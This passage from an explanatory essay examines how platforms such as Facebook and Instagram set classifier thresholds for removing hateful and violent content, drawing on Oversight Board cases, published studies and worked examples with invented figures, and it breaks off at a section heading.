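In July 2024 Human Rights Watch posted a video on Instagram and Facebook with an Arabic caption saying that Hamas-led armed groups had committed war crimes and crimes against humanity in their attack on southern Israel. Meta's software removed it under the rule against supporting dangerous organisations, probably because it gave more weight to the group's name than to the accusation. Formal appeals failed, and the post was restored only after someone intervened informally, according to Human Rights Watch's *Oversight Board Rules 'From the River to the Sea' Isn't Hate Speech*. Most people whose posts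 are removed have no informal contact at Meta. The appeals should have caught the error, since anyone who read the caption would see that it condemned Hamas.

### What affected users report

In October 2023, Human Rights Watch asked the public, in English, Arabic and Hebrew, for examples of wrongly restricted posts about Israel and Palestine from any point of view. For *Meta's Broken Promises* (2023), it reviewed 1,285 reports and accepted 1,050, after excluding those with too little evidence and screening for incitement. All but one of the accepted cases concerned peaceful support for Palestinians, and some of the posts described human rights abuses. In more than 300 cases, the user had no way to appeal.

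The organisation warns that this split may not match the overall pattern of removals. People who distrust Meta are more likely to answer such a call, and a group known for criticising Israel may hear from fewer Israelis. Staff checked each case, so the collection does show that wrongful restrictions happened in large numbers.

Black, trans and gender-queer users have also faced disproportionate removals and inconsistent enforcement, according to earlier studies that Chance and colleagues review. Some also experienced shadow banning, in which a platform quietly shows a person's posts to fewer people. Research that Hartmann and colleagues cite found that wrongful removals have led disabled people to censor themselves and withdraw from platforms. As with Arabic posts, a group's higher removal rate may partly reflect more violations. To find the error rate, someone has to read a sample of the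 removed posts and reapply the rule, as Human Rights Watch did for the posts it received.

### Teaching the software the difference

The most direct remedy is to add the missing examples. In the invented training set, "gay" appears in 60 hateful comments and 12 harmless ones. Adding 48 harmless comments that contain the word makes the numbers equal, so the word alone no longer indicates whether a comment is hateful. But the classifier may then miss hateful comments that contain no slurs. If the polite remark about the gay teacher scored high mainly because it contained "gay", its score will now drop. The platform therefore also needs to add hateful comments without slurs, so that the classifier learns what else makes a comment hateful.

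A platform that uses a language model can write the exception into the prompt. Gligorić and colleagues gave GPT-4 a definition of use and mention, told it that mentioning hateful language does not make a text hateful, showed it examples and asked it to reason step by step. The share of counter-speech it wrongly flagged fell from 8.9% to 1.5%, though the share of real hate it caught also fell slightly, from 80% to 77.6%.

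Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how common counter-speech is. If 100 of the 9,800 permitted comments in the worked example answer hate, and all 200 violations are hate speech, the instructions would save about 7 supportive comments and let through about 5 more hateful ones. With only 50 counter-speech replies, they would save about 4 and still let through the extra 5. The two effects balance when there are roughly three hateful comments for every such reply.

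Exceptions for reclaimed slurs have worked less well. *Policy Over Purpose* added a line about reclaimed language to ShieldGemma's policy, which lowered the model's scores for reclaimed uses but also lowered its scores for derogatory posts, by about half as much. Posts that quote abuse usually contain a cue such as "called me", but a post with a reclaimed slur may contain no cue to how the slur is meant, and no instruction can supply one.

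### Sending these subjects to people

Human review would have helped the Brazilian post, because any Portuguese speaker could read the words on the picture. In the wampum belt and Arabic cases, however, human reviewers made the mistakes. Platforms need to prepare reviewers before sending them such posts. The Board found that Meta gave its Arabic-speaking reviewers instructions in English, and asked it to translate the guidance into their dialects. After the wampum belt case, it asked Meta to test how accurately reviewers apply the exceptions for art and for condemnation, and whether accuracy depends on where a reviewer lives. Both reviewers of the belt post worked in the Asia-Pacific region, far from the events it described, although Meta argued that they didn't need to know that history to decide correctly.

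The Board also wanted Meta to study whether second reviewers do better when they know that someone has contested the first decision. Meta's reviewers had recorded no reasons in either case, so the company could not learn whether they had overlooked the exception, misunderstood it or never read the caption. Even a one-line reason would help Meta tell these errors apart.

### Abusers who claim the exception

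The main objection to these exceptions is that abusers will exploit them. A man who wants to call gay men vermin can write, "My neighbour says gay men are vermin. Shocking, but has anyone checked the crime figures?" Gligorić and colleagues warn that harmful content could spread in the form of counter-speech, and that people can use quotation to hide what they mean. Counter-speech can also become harassment when people use it to hound their political opponents. Some people also object to seeing slurs repeated, even in good faith.

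This is a reason to judge the whole comment instead of accepting a label. The neighbour comment repeats the insult and then invites readers to believe it, whereas the woman on the tram does nothing to support the man who abused her. Under Meta's existing guidance, a stated good intention does not always exempt a hateful post from removal. A platform can also limit the exception so that an apparent quotation goes to a reviewer instead of being deleted automatically. An abuser who pretends to be quoting may then keep the comment online for longer, but it can still be removed, and the platform can count the false quotations its reviewers find to learn how often people abuse the exception.

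Abusers can also exploit weak exceptions to get supportive posts removed. The man who posted the Arabic words told the Board that homophobic trolls had been mass-reporting his account. One reviewer who saw a slur and ignored the caption was enough to remove the post, and three of the five reviewers made that mistake.

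## Setting the threshold

Better training examples and clearer exceptions can improve a classifier's scores, but a platform still has to decide how high a comment must score before the software removes it. A lower threshold catches more abuse but also deletes more harmless comments, so the choice depends on how much harm it does to leave abuse up compared with deleting harmless comments.

### A rule based on costs

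Suppose a classifier gives a comment a probability p of breaking the rules, and the platform can only delete it or leave it up. Let c_FP be the cost of a wrongful removal and c_FN the cost of a miss. Deleting the comment is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so on average it costs (1 − p) × c_FP. Leaving it up is a mistake with probability p and costs p × c_FN on average. Deletion is the cheaper choice when

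p × c_FN > (1 − p) × c_FP,

which rearranges to

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

The right-hand side is the threshold. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.50. If a wrongful removal is nine times as bad as a miss, it is 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.90. If a miss is four times as bad as a wrongful removal, it is 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.20.

The threshold depends only on how bad a wrongful removal is relative to a missed violation, so the platform doesn't have to put a value on either one separately. It has to decide how many harmless comments it would delete to remove one more violation. The formula can also be used to calculate the ratio implied by an existing threshold. A platform that removes comments at 0.90 is treating one wrongful removal as being as bad as nine missed violations, perhaps without realizing it.

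A wrongful removal does more harm when it also brings a penalty. In 2023, Human Rights Watch documented bans on liking, commenting and sharing that lasted from 24 hours to three months. If an automated removal can lead to such a ban, the platform should either require more confidence before removing the comment or drop the penalty.

A larger audience increases the harm from leaving a toxic comment up, but it also increases the harm from wrongly removing an acceptable one, so the ratio between the two may hardly change. A large audience is therefore a better reason to have a person check the comment than to move the threshold.

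### Different costs for different harms

A missed threat can lead to an assault, while a missed insult usually just annoys someone. The table gives invented figures for the harm done by a mistake on each of four kinds of comment.

| Kind of comment | Cost of a wrongful removal | Cost of a miss | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat of violence | 1 | 4 | 0.20 |
| Encouragement of self-harm | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
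| Attack on a group | 3 | 2 | 0.60 |
| Personal insult | 9 | 1 | 0.90 |

Encouragement of self-harm gets a higher threshold than threats because the comments most easily mistaken for it include accounts of recovery and requests for help, and deleting those can also do serious harm.

These thresholds require a separate score for each kind of harm. Suppose the comment about the bus has a 30% chance of being a threat, and "That's the dumbest argument I've read all week" has a 70% chance of being a forbidden insult. With a single threshold of 0.50, the platform would delete the second comment and keep the first. With the thresholds in the table, it would do the reverse.

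The formula can't determine how bad it is to leave up a harmful comment or to remove an acceptable one. The target of an insult and the person who wrote it will judge this differently, as will a free-speech campaigner and an anti-racism group. A platform can ask all of them, but someone still has to choose a ratio between the two harms. Publishing that ratio would at least let outsiders debate it.

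### Calibration

The formula also works only if p is a true probability. A classifier is calibrated if its scores match the share of comments that break the rules, so that about 70% of the comments it scores at 0.70 do. A platform can check this by sorting comments into bands of similar scores and having trained reviewers label a random sample from each band. If only 120 of 200 comments scored around 0.90 break the rules, the probability for that band is about 0.60, and the platform can use that as p instead of the score.

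Raw scores often fail this check because training data contain far more abuse than real traffic does. Suppose a classifier is calibrated on a dataset in which half the comments break the rules, and a platform uses it where only 2% do. A score of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1 in the dataset. Violations are much rarer on the platform, so the odds shrink to

9 × (2 / 98) ≈ 0.18,

which is a probability of about 16%. To be 90% sure, the platform would need a raw score of about 0.998. (This assumes that violations and harmless comments each look much the same in both places.) A platform that reads the raw 0.90 as a probability would be wrong about most of the comments it deletes at that score.

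A classifier can also be calibrated on average but not for a particular group. Suppose 1,000 comments in standard English score about 0.90 and 900 of them break the rules, while 100 comments in African American English get the same score and only 40 do. Overall, 940 of the 1,100 comments break the rules, or 85%, which is fairly close to the 90% the score predicts. But if the platform deleted comments at this score, it would remove 60 harmless comments in African American English along with 40 violations.

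### One million comments

Suppose users post 1,000,000 comments, of which 10,000 break the rules, and the platform compares two thresholds.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Violations removed | 8,000 (80%) | 4,000 (40%) |
| Violations left up | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Permitted comments removed | 9,900 (1%) | 495 (0.05%) |
| Precision | 45% | 89% |

Moving from the low threshold to the high one prevents 9,405 wrongful removals but leaves up 4,000 more violations. The high threshold is better if leaving up a violation is less than about 2.4 times as bad as removing a harmless comment (9,405 / 4,000 ≈ 2.4). With the earlier table's weights for these errors, the low threshold is better for threats and the high one is better for insults.

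For threats, the choice between the low and high thresholds affects only the 13,405 comments that score between them, and 30% of those break the rules. Judged by precision alone, the high threshold would look better here too, but precision is a poor guide because it also counts the comments that score above both thresholds, which the platform deletes either way. A platform deciding whether to move its threshold should have people read the comments that score between the old and new ones.

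Suppose the permitted comments include 5,000 supportive ones, such as the report from the tram and the account of recovery. They share words with abuse, so the classifier flags 20% of them at the low threshold and 3% at the high one. Raising the threshold therefore cuts the number of supportive comments wrongly removed from 1,000 to 150, but increases their share of all wrongful removals from 10% (1,000 of 9,900) to 30% (150 of 495).

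Most other harmless comments that the low threshold catches have middling scores, so a higher threshold keeps nearly all of them up. Supportive comments that contain a slur often score high and still come down. A supportive comment is about 22 times as likely to be wrongly removed as any other permitted comment at the low threshold, and about 86 times as likely at the high one. Raising the threshold helps people who answer or report abuse, but it helps everyone else more. Someone who compares samples of wrongful removals from before and after the change might conclude that the platform had started to target people who answer or report abuse.

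Lowering the threshold helps less with implicit hate than with open violations. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 violations are implicit, and the classifier catches 30% of them at the low threshold and 5% at the high one. Lowering the threshold would then catch 500 more implicit comments and 3,500 more open violations, but the platform would wrongly delete 9,405 harmless comments. It would still miss 2,000 violations, 1,400 of them implicit. If implicit hate is the main problem, a better classifier will do more than a lower threshold.

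### Lower thresholds in October 2023

After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, violent and graphic posts surged on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta lowered some of its thresholds. According to the Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision, Meta lowered the confidence its graphic-content classifier needed to remove posts from Israel and Gaza, in every language. Meta expected to miss fewer violations but delete more harmless posts. It also stopped giving users strikes, which can lead to account suspension, when software removed a video for matching one that its specialists had already judged to be violating. Without a strike, a wrongful removal does less harm to the user, which is an argument for a lower threshold.

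In the second week of November, an Instagram user posted a video that appeared to show victims of an attack at or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza City. People, including children, lay injured or lifeless. The caption, in Arabic and English, blamed the Israeli army, and the user tagged news and human rights organisations. Meta's software removed the video under the rule on graphic violence, which forbids showing internal organs. Software also rejected the user's appeal because the classifier had "a high confidence level" that the video broke the rule.

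After the Board took the case, Meta decided that it couldn't tell whether the video showed internal organs. It said that even if organs were visible, the video should have stayed up behind a warning screen because the user was raising awareness. Meta restored the video with the screen, and the Board agreed with that decision but objected that Meta still kept the video out of adults' recommendations.

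The case is weaker evidence against the lower threshold than it seems, because if the classifier was highly confident, it might have removed the video under the old threshold too. The problem was that the classifier assigned high confidence to a judgment that Meta's own staff could not make. The Board also found that Meta's automated systems did not appear to be set up to add a warning screen when a caption condemned the violence, which a higher threshold would not have fixed.

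The Board accepted that a crisis can justify temporary limits on speech, but it rejected the idea that safety justifies favouring removal when graphic posts document possible war crimes. It also argued that circumstances had changed between October and November. During the Hamas attack, terrorists used social media to broadcast their atrocities. A month later, few journalists could get into Gaza and internet access there was unreliable, so residents' videos were an important source of information. Wrongful removals had therefore become more harmful, but Meta had still not restored its old thresholds by 11 December.

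### The comment filters

The widely reported drop from 80% to 25% concerns a different system, Instagram's filter for hostile comments. According to Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, Meta first lowered the threshold to 40% for the region, including Israel and Lebanon, a step missing from The Intercept's account. That worked well in most places, but violent comments kept coming from the Palestinian areas, so Meta lowered the threshold there to 25%. Schechner and colleagues (2023) describe the same order of events in *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments*, a Wall Street Journal story. The three reports agree, but they don't confirm one another because the other two rely on the Journal's reporting.

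If the percentages were calibrated probabilities, a threshold of 80% would imply that wrongly hiding a comment is four times as bad as missing a hostile one. A threshold of 25% would imply that a miss is three times as bad as wrongly hiding a comment, and about three in four comments scoring just above 25% would be harmless. Hiding a comment does less damage than deleting it, which justifies a lower threshold for hiding, but the reason for setting a lower threshold for Palestinians than for their neighbours is less obvious.

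A Meta spokesperson told the Journal that more comments from Palestinians broke the rules, so Meta had to lower the threshold there to match its results elsewhere. This argument could be sound. Suppose the scores were calibrated for the region as a whole, and the odds that a comment was hostile were twice as high in the Palestinian territories as elsewhere. A comment that scored 25% there would then have odds of

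(0.25 / 0.75) × 2 ≈ 0.67,

the same as a comment that scored 40% elsewhere (0.40 / 0.60 ≈ 0.67). The lower number would be equal treatment.

But this works only if the classifier can tell hostile comments from harmless ones equally well in both places. Schechner and colleagues reported that Meta's tools had struggled with Palestinian Arabic, and BSR had suspected the same a year earlier. A weak classifier gives harmless and hostile comments similar scores, so lowering its threshold hides many of both. People who know the dialect could settle whether this is happening by reading a sample of Palestinian comments that scored between 25% and 40%.

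Staff also objected that Meta seemed to be breaking its promise to apply its rules equally around the world. One employee wrote in an internal forum for Muslim staff, "What we're saying and what we're doing seem completely opposed". A single threshold would not have kept that promise either if the same score meant different things in different dialects. Meta would have had to show that the comments it hid in each place were about equally likely to break its rules.

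### Higher thresholds in January 2025

Meta moved in the other direction fifteen months later. Zuckerberg (2025), in *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, announced that Meta would focus its filters on illegal and severe violations and require much higher confidence before they removed anything. It would act on less severe violations only after someone reported them. He called this a tradeoff that would "catch less bad stuff" but wrongly remove fewer people's posts and accounts. He also argued that wrongly censoring even 1% of posts would affect millions of people. On a platform of that size, leaving up a small share of abuse also affects millions.

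In December 2024, Meta was removing millions of items every day, and it estimated that one or two in every ten removals might have been mistakes, excluding large-scale spam attacks. It then turned off the automated systems that made too many mistakes, gave other classifiers more signals and raised thresholds. In some cases it began to require several layers of review before a removal. By the end of March 2025, it had halved its mistakes in the United States compared with the last quarter of 2024, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025).

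Meta didn't explain how it calculated that figure, as Engadget pointed out in *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Suppose Meta had been making 1,000 removals, 150 of them wrong. It could halve its mistakes to 75 by removing half as much with the same accuracy, but its correct removals would also fall, from 850 to 425. It could also halve its mistakes by dropping 75 wrongful removals and keeping all the correct ones, which would raise its precision from 85% to 92%. Meta has since published precision figures of roughly 90%, which suggest some real improvement, but Social Media Today, a trade news site, noted that a company that removes far less will make fewer mistakes.

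Removals did fall. Engadget reported that Meta took action on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content on Facebook in the first quarter of 2025, its lowest figure since 2018. Across a range of rules, Meta's software also found a smaller share of violations before users reported them, and users appealed less often and won back fewer posts. Meta may have restored fewer posts because it made fewer mistakes, or only because it removed fewer posts.

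The last quarter of 2024 is an uncertain baseline too. According to Tech Policy Press, Meta told European regulators that it had recognised and reversed excessive enforcement in late 2024, apparently independently of the rule changes of early 2025. If some thresholds went up before the new year, a comparison with that quarter understates the total effect.

Meta reported little change in prevalence for most violations. Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 6–7 to 7–8 views in every 10,000, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. Because these are ranges, the rise could be anywhere from almost nothing to about a third. Graphic violence rose from 6–7 to about 9 views in every 10,000, which Meta attributed partly to its effort to reduce mistakes.

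The stable figures for other violations are harder to interpret. SMEX, a digital-rights organisation based in Lebanon, argued that they probably don't reflect what is happening on Meta's platforms, because the January changes also affected what Meta counts as a violation. This objection is strongest for hate speech, since Meta narrowed its hate-speech rule on the day it announced the new thresholds. If Meta had labelled a sample of comments from March under both the old and new rules, it could have separated the effect of the rule change from that of the new thresholds.

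Higher thresholds should also have spared some supportive posts. EFF was encouraged by Meta's admission that automated flagging had caused many mistakes, and noted reports from the same week that some of those mistakes had heavily censored LGBTQ+ content. But posts that contain a reclaimed slur can still score high enough to be removed.

### Waiting for a report

Under report-first enforcement, Meta's software no longer acts on less severe violations until someone reports them. This protects comments like the one about the tram, because readers are unlikely to report them. A report is also evidence of a violation, since people report violations more often than harmless comments.

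A comment that nobody reports stays up regardless of its score. Taken strictly, this applies even to an insult that the software rates 99% likely to break the rules. Under the cost formula, that makes sense only if a wrongful removal is more than 99 times as bad as a miss. If Meta doesn't trust its classifiers' 99% scores to be right 99% of the time, it should recalibrate the classifiers. The policy is weakest in groups whose members agree with one another. If everyone in a group thinks gay teachers are dangerous, nobody there will report the remark about one.

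How many violations are found through user reports also depends on how hard it is to file a report. Until now, Facebook and Instagram users in the European Union have needed between 11 and 20 clicks to report illegal content, according to trend's *Änderungen bei Instagram und Facebook nach Strafdrohung* (2026). Meta has promised to reduce this to two, after the European Commission found in October 2025 that it might be breaking the EU's Digital Services Act and could be fined. In *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, Ströbele Romero (2026) calls the improvements superficial and says that problems such as unjustified account bans remain unsolved. Easier reporting will also make it easier for trolls to mass-report queer accounts.

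The platform then has to act on the reports. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed?* (2026), by the Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, a Danish government centre, compares eight platforms' own figures for the second half of 2025. For every 100 items that EU users reported as illegal, Facebook took 9 actions and Instagram 19, compared with 53 on YouTube and 64 on X. The centre warns that a low figure may mean either that a platform ignores valid reports or that many reports are unfounded, and that platforms may count actions differently.

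Unfounded reports are a less convincing explanation when the reports come from trusted flaggers, organisations chosen for their expertise in spotting illegal content. Yet Facebook took only 3 actions for every 100 items they reported, and Instagram took 15. Most of their reports to Facebook concerned fraud, so its figure is weak evidence about hate speech. The centre also cites a study in which experts reported 1,130 cases of illegal hate speech to Facebook, X and TikTok between January 2023 and June 2024. The platforms removed 247, and Facebook removed the smallest share. Facebook was therefore responding weakly to reports before the policy that relies on them.

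Meta has begun using language models to take content out of its reviewers' queues when the models are highly confident that it breaks no rule. This also requires a threshold, and wrongly clearing content leaves up a violation that a reviewer might have caught.

### What outsiders found after the 2025 change

The Danish centre also cites a finding by the organisation Digitalt Ansvar that Meta reduced content moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025, and attributes the fall to the changes Meta announced that January. Meta's own estimate of its mistakes allows a rough calculation of how much correct moderation was lost. If Instagram took 100 actions before the change and 20 were mistakes, the top of Meta's range, then 80 were correct. After a 74% fall it would take 26 actions, so even if all of them were correct, 54 of the 80 correct actions would be gone.

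The calculation combines figures that count different things. Meta's estimate was not specific to Instagram in Europe, and some of the actions that stopped had enforced rules Meta has since deleted. People may also have posted fewer violations. Still, if at most one removal in five was a mistake, avoiding mistakes can't explain most of such a large fall.

HateAid (2025), a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, found that Facebook and Instagram removed a significantly smaller share of illegal content in early 2025, while TikTok and X improved slightly. If removal of illegal content fell too, Meta's promised focus on illegal and severe violations did not work as intended.

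The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tested Instagram in early 2026. It reported 253 accounts and posts that it judged broke Instagram's rules, and within two weeks Instagram had removed 19 of them, or about 7%, according to JNS's *ADL says that Instagram removed just 7% of extremist content it reported*. Meta replied that it had removed more than two-thirds of the items before the ADL published its report, and that some of the rest broke no rule. Both figures can be right if Meta removed most of the items after those two weeks, when most people who would ever see them may already have done so. The ADL's *How Meta's Content Moderation Practices Risk Turning Instagram into a Hub* blames the 2025 changes for a dramatic increase in antisemitism and extremism, but a single round of reports can't show whether enforcement got worse.

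The Center for Countering Digital Hate warned in *More Transparency and Less Spin* that Meta could halt enforcement in 97% of key areas, including hate speech and bullying. It estimated that 277 million more harmful posts could appear each year, according to NYU Tandon's *277 million more harmful posts could flood Facebook and Instagram, study says*. Meta's later prevalence figures, for early 2025, don't show a rise on that scale, but they measure harm by Meta's new rules. In the NYU Tandon article, Yaël Eisenstat of Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research group at New York University, argued that without real transparency nobody outside the company can know how much its software or its users' reports catch.

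Users' reports are also an ambiguous measure. Reports of hate speech on Facebook in the EU fell by about 19% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, and reports of bullying fell by about 30%, according to Social Media Today. There may have been less abuse, or people may have stopped expecting a response. 404 Media's *Meta Users Feel Less Safe Since It Weakened ‘Hateful Conduct’ Policy* describes a survey of 7,000 users from groups that Meta's rules protect, most of whom said they felt less safe than before January 2025. Advocacy groups ran the survey, and respondents could hardly separate the effect of new thresholds from that of new rules.

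### Thresholds that differ by language

If toxicity scores mean different things in different languages, a platform that uses the same raw threshold for all of them treats those languages unequally. The platform can fix this by calibrating each language separately and applying one threshold to the corrected probabilities. The raw cutoffs then differ by language but correspond to the same estimated probability that a comment is toxic.

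This is difficult for small languages. If reviewers label only 30 comments from a score band and find that 60% break the rules, the true share could easily be anywhere from about 42% to 78%. Getting more labels requires people who speak the language. The Danish centre found that Facebook and Instagram together list 2,961 moderators who speak Spanish and 1,923 who speak Portuguese, but three who speak Estonian, two who speak Latvian and one who speaks Maltese. One moderator may count towards several languages, and the figures don't show how many hours anyone works. If Meta responds to the uncertainty with a cautious high threshold, Maltese speakers will see more abuse, but if it uses the Spanish threshold, they may lose more harmless comments.

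### Thresholds that differ by group

Separate calibration also helps when a classifier overrates comments that mention a particular group. But even with a perfectly calibrated classifier, a platform can wrongly delete a larger share of the harmless comments about one group than about other subjects. Suppose the classifier gives every comment a score of either 0.80 or 0.02, and both scores are accurate. Of 1,000 comments about gay people, 100 score 0.80, and 20 of those are harmless. Of 1,000 comments about gardening, 10 score 0.80, and 2 of those are harmless. If the platform deletes everything that scores 0.80, 80% of its removals are correct on both subjects. But it wrongly deletes about 2.2% of the harmless comments about gay people and only 0.2% of those about gardening, because gay people attract more abuse.

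A platform could raise the threshold for comments about gay people until the two rates match. Gay people would then lose fewer comments about their own lives, and it seems unfair for them to lose comments because of the abuse aimed at them. But they would also have to read more of that abuse, and abusers would face a more lenient rule for attacking them than for attacking anyone else. A threshold based on the author's identity instead of the subject would avoid some of these problems, but the platform would have to know or guess who is gay, and that information is dangerous to hold.

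Varying the threshold by reader is easier to defend. When Meta began waiting for reports before acting, it made an exception for teenagers, and its software still hides bullying from them without a report. Adults can still see the comment, so hiding it by mistake harms the writer less than deleting it would. Missed bullying may also hurt a teenager more than an adult.

### Thresholds that differ in a crisis

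Platforms have a reasonable case for lowering thresholds in a crisis. Violations increase faster than a platform can hire reviewers, and a call to attack a particular street is more dangerous when armed men are nearby. A sudden rise in violations also makes the old calibration out of date, so the same raw score may now mean a higher probability that a comment breaks the rules.

The main argument against lowering every threshold is that a crisis also makes wrongful removals more harmful. People post more graphic footage to document abuses, and some of it may help others stay safe or later serve as evidence. A platform can account for both effects by lowering the threshold only for content that has become more dangerous, such as threats or footage filmed by attackers, and leaving it unchanged for posts that report or condemn violence. That requires classifiers or reviewers that can tell the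 two kinds of content apart.

Temporary measures also tend to last. Meta's lower thresholds were still in force nine weeks after the attack, and its pandemic rules for closing reports lasted more than three years. The Oversight Board has repeatedly asked for a principled and transparent framework for moderating during conflicts. Such a framework could give each emergency threshold an end date. To keep a threshold past that date, Meta would have to justify it with a fresh sample of the posts it had removed.

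## Choosing what happens to uncertain comments

A platform with one threshold must either delete a comment or leave it up, however unsure the classifier is. With two thresholds, the platform can delete comments that score above the upper one, leave up those that score below the lower one, and handle those in between differently, for example by asking a person to read them.

### Reviewing the band

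In the example of one million comments, 13,405 fall between the low and high thresholds, and 4,000 of those break the rules. Reviewers who are right 90% of the time would remove 3,600 of the violations and wrongly remove about 940 permitted comments.

| | Low threshold only | High threshold only | Both, with reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations removed | 8,000 | 4,000 | 7,600 |
| Violations left up | 2,000 | 6,000 | 2,400 |
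| Permitted comments removed | 9,900 | 495 | about 1,435 |
| Precision | 45% | 89% | 84% |
| Comments that people read | 0 | 0 | 13,405 |

Compared with the low threshold alone, the reviewers miss 400 more violations but leave up about 8,465 more permitted comments. At a minute per comment, the review takes about 223 hours.

If reviewers have time for only 5,000 comments, the platform needs a default for the other 8,405. Assuming the 5,000 are typical of the band, the platform would catch about 5,340 violations in total and wrongly remove about 850 comments if it left the rest up. If it deleted the rest, it would catch about 7,850 and wrongly remove about 6,740. A platform with too few reviewers therefore still has to choose between missing violations and wrongly removing comments, even if it describes its system as human review.

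Some of the comments that most need human review also fall outside the band. Of the 5,000 supportive comments in the example, 850 fall in the band, and reviewers would wrongly remove 85 of them. Another 150 score above the upper threshold, so the software deletes them without review. Of the 2,000 implicitly hateful comments, 1,400 score below the lower threshold and never reach a reviewer. A platform can partly fix this by sending some comments to reviewers regardless of score, such as those that appear to quote abuse or are reported by their target.

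### How wide the band should be

The earlier cost formula can be extended to include a reviewer. If a reviewer is right with probability a, review does less expected harm than leaving the comment up when

p > (1 − a) × c_FP / [(1 − a) × c_FP + a × c_FN],

and less than deleting it when

p < a × c_FP / [a × c_FP + (1 − a) × c_FN].

These two values are the lower and upper thresholds. If both errors are equally bad and reviewers are right 90% of the time, the band runs from 0.10 to 0.90. If they are right 70% of the time, it shrinks to between 0.30 and 0.70, and if they do no better than chance, it disappears. The next table uses the invented costs from the previous section and a reviewer accuracy of 90%.

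| Kind of comment | Leave up below | Delete above |
|---|---|---|
| Threat of violence | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Encouragement of self-harm | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Attack on a group | 0.14 | 0.93 |
| Personal insult | 0.50 | 0.99 |

Software should delete a probable threat once its score reaches 0.69, because a reviewer would wrongly clear one real threat in ten. It should almost always leave insults to a reviewer, because wrongly removing a comment is the worse error there. The formulas leave out reviewers' time, which matters most for threats, because sending comments to review from a score of 0.03 could add a huge number of harmless ones to the queue.

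### Actions short of deletion

Software can also act on a comment in the uncertain band without deleting it. Each action does some harm when the judgement is wrong.

| Action | If the comment is harmless | If the comment breaks the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Hide it behind a click | The writer loses most readers and may not know | Anyone who clicks can read it, including the target |
| Demote it | The writer loses some readers and may not know | Fewer people see it, but the target may be one of them |
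| Put a warning screen over it | Readers may skip it or distrust the writer | Readers who click through see all of it |
| Ask the writer to reconsider before posting | The writer loses a few seconds and may feel accused | A determined abuser posts it anyway |
| Hold it until a person has read it | It appears late, perhaps too late to be useful | Nobody sees it unless the reviewer makes a mistake |

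Suppose that a wrongful deletion and a visible violation each do one unit of harm, a wrongly hidden comment does 0.2 units, and a hidden violation does 0.3. Leaving the whole band up would then do 4,000 units of harm, deleting it would do 9,405, and hiding it would do 0.2 × 9,405 + 0.3 × 4,000 ≈ 3,080. Review would result in about 1,340 units and take reviewers' time. Hiding is therefore a reasonable fallback when there aren't enough reviewers.

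But hiding works less well for abuse aimed at one person, who is likely to click. If a hidden violation does 60% as much harm as a visible one, hiding the band leads to a loss of about 4,280 units, more than doing nothing would. Demotion has the same weakness. It can keep the polite remark about the gay teacher from reaching thousands of strangers, but it does little for a woman who gets a notification each time a stranger writes to her.

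Warning screens suit images better than short comments. A reader can decide whether to look at a graphic photograph of a bombed hospital, but she will have read a one-line comment as soon as she clicks to reveal it. A screen over the recovery comment would also suggest that having recovered is somehow dangerous.

A prompt is such a minor interruption that a platform can use it at lower scores than any other action. The man writing the birthday greeting would only have to press "post" again. However, abusers can learn from prompts which wordings the software detects, and keep rephrasing until no prompt appears.

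Holding a comment protects the target best, but it works only if the review queue is short. Little is lost when a birthday greeting appears two days late, but a comment from someone who is thinking about hurting themselves should never wait in a general queue.

### What hiding and deleting do to later comments

These calculations count only the harm done by the comment itself, but moderation can also change what people write next. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2023) measured this on Facebook in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*. Cheng worked at Meta. Facebook used two thresholds with its classifier for violence and incitement. It hid comments that scored between the two, so readers saw them only if they chose to show all comments. It deleted comments that scored above the upper threshold, warned the writers, and suspended them for 24 hours if they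 had recently broken a rule.

The researchers compared comments that scored just above a threshold with comments that scored just below it, which should be nearly alike. Comparing all deleted comments with all surviving ones would be misleading, because the deleted ones were worse to begin with. Some comments below the threshold are deleted after users report them, and other systems keep some above it up, so the researchers divided the jump in later behaviour by the jump in the chance of deletion. With invented numbers, if the chance of deletion jumps from 20% to 80% at the threshold and later violations fall by 0.06 per person, each deletion prevents 0.06 / 0.60 = 0.10 violations on average.

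The data covered 412 million public comments that adult Americans wrote in English between June and August 2022. The table compares the average just below the deletion threshold with the estimated effect of a deletion.

| | Average just below the threshold | Effect of deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Later comments in threads of 20 or fewer | 27.7 | −13.2 |
| Later comments hidden or deleted in those threads | 1.5 | −0.95 |
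| First-time offender's comments over the next week | 13 | −4.6 |
| First-time offender's comments hidden or deleted that week | 0.23 | −0.12 |

In short threads, most of the fall in rule-breaking came from other people, since it was 0.88 even without the original writer's comments. Deletion had no clear effect in threads that already had more than 20 comments. After four weeks, first-time offenders were commenting about as much as before, but Facebook was still hiding or deleting fewer of their comments. Rule-breaking fell similarly among repeat offenders.

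Hiding comments had small, statistically insignificant effects on both threads and writers. It still reduces how many people see a comment, but a platform shouldn't expect it to teach anyone the rules. One possible reason is that deletion came with a warning, while the paper mentions no warning for hiding.

The study measures effects only at the two thresholds, so hiding might do more at a higher score. Comments just below the upper threshold were already hidden, so the study compares deletion with hiding and may understate the effect of deletion. It counts only comments that Facebook hid or deleted as rule-breaking, so a writer who learned to phrase abuse more carefully would appear to break the rules less often.

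The researchers also did not separate rightful deletions from wrongful ones. When a short thread loses nearly half of its later comments, the deletion may have prevented a fight. But if wrongful deletions have the same effect, a thread where the report from the tram was deleted would lose much of the conversation about what happened to her.

### How often moderators disagree

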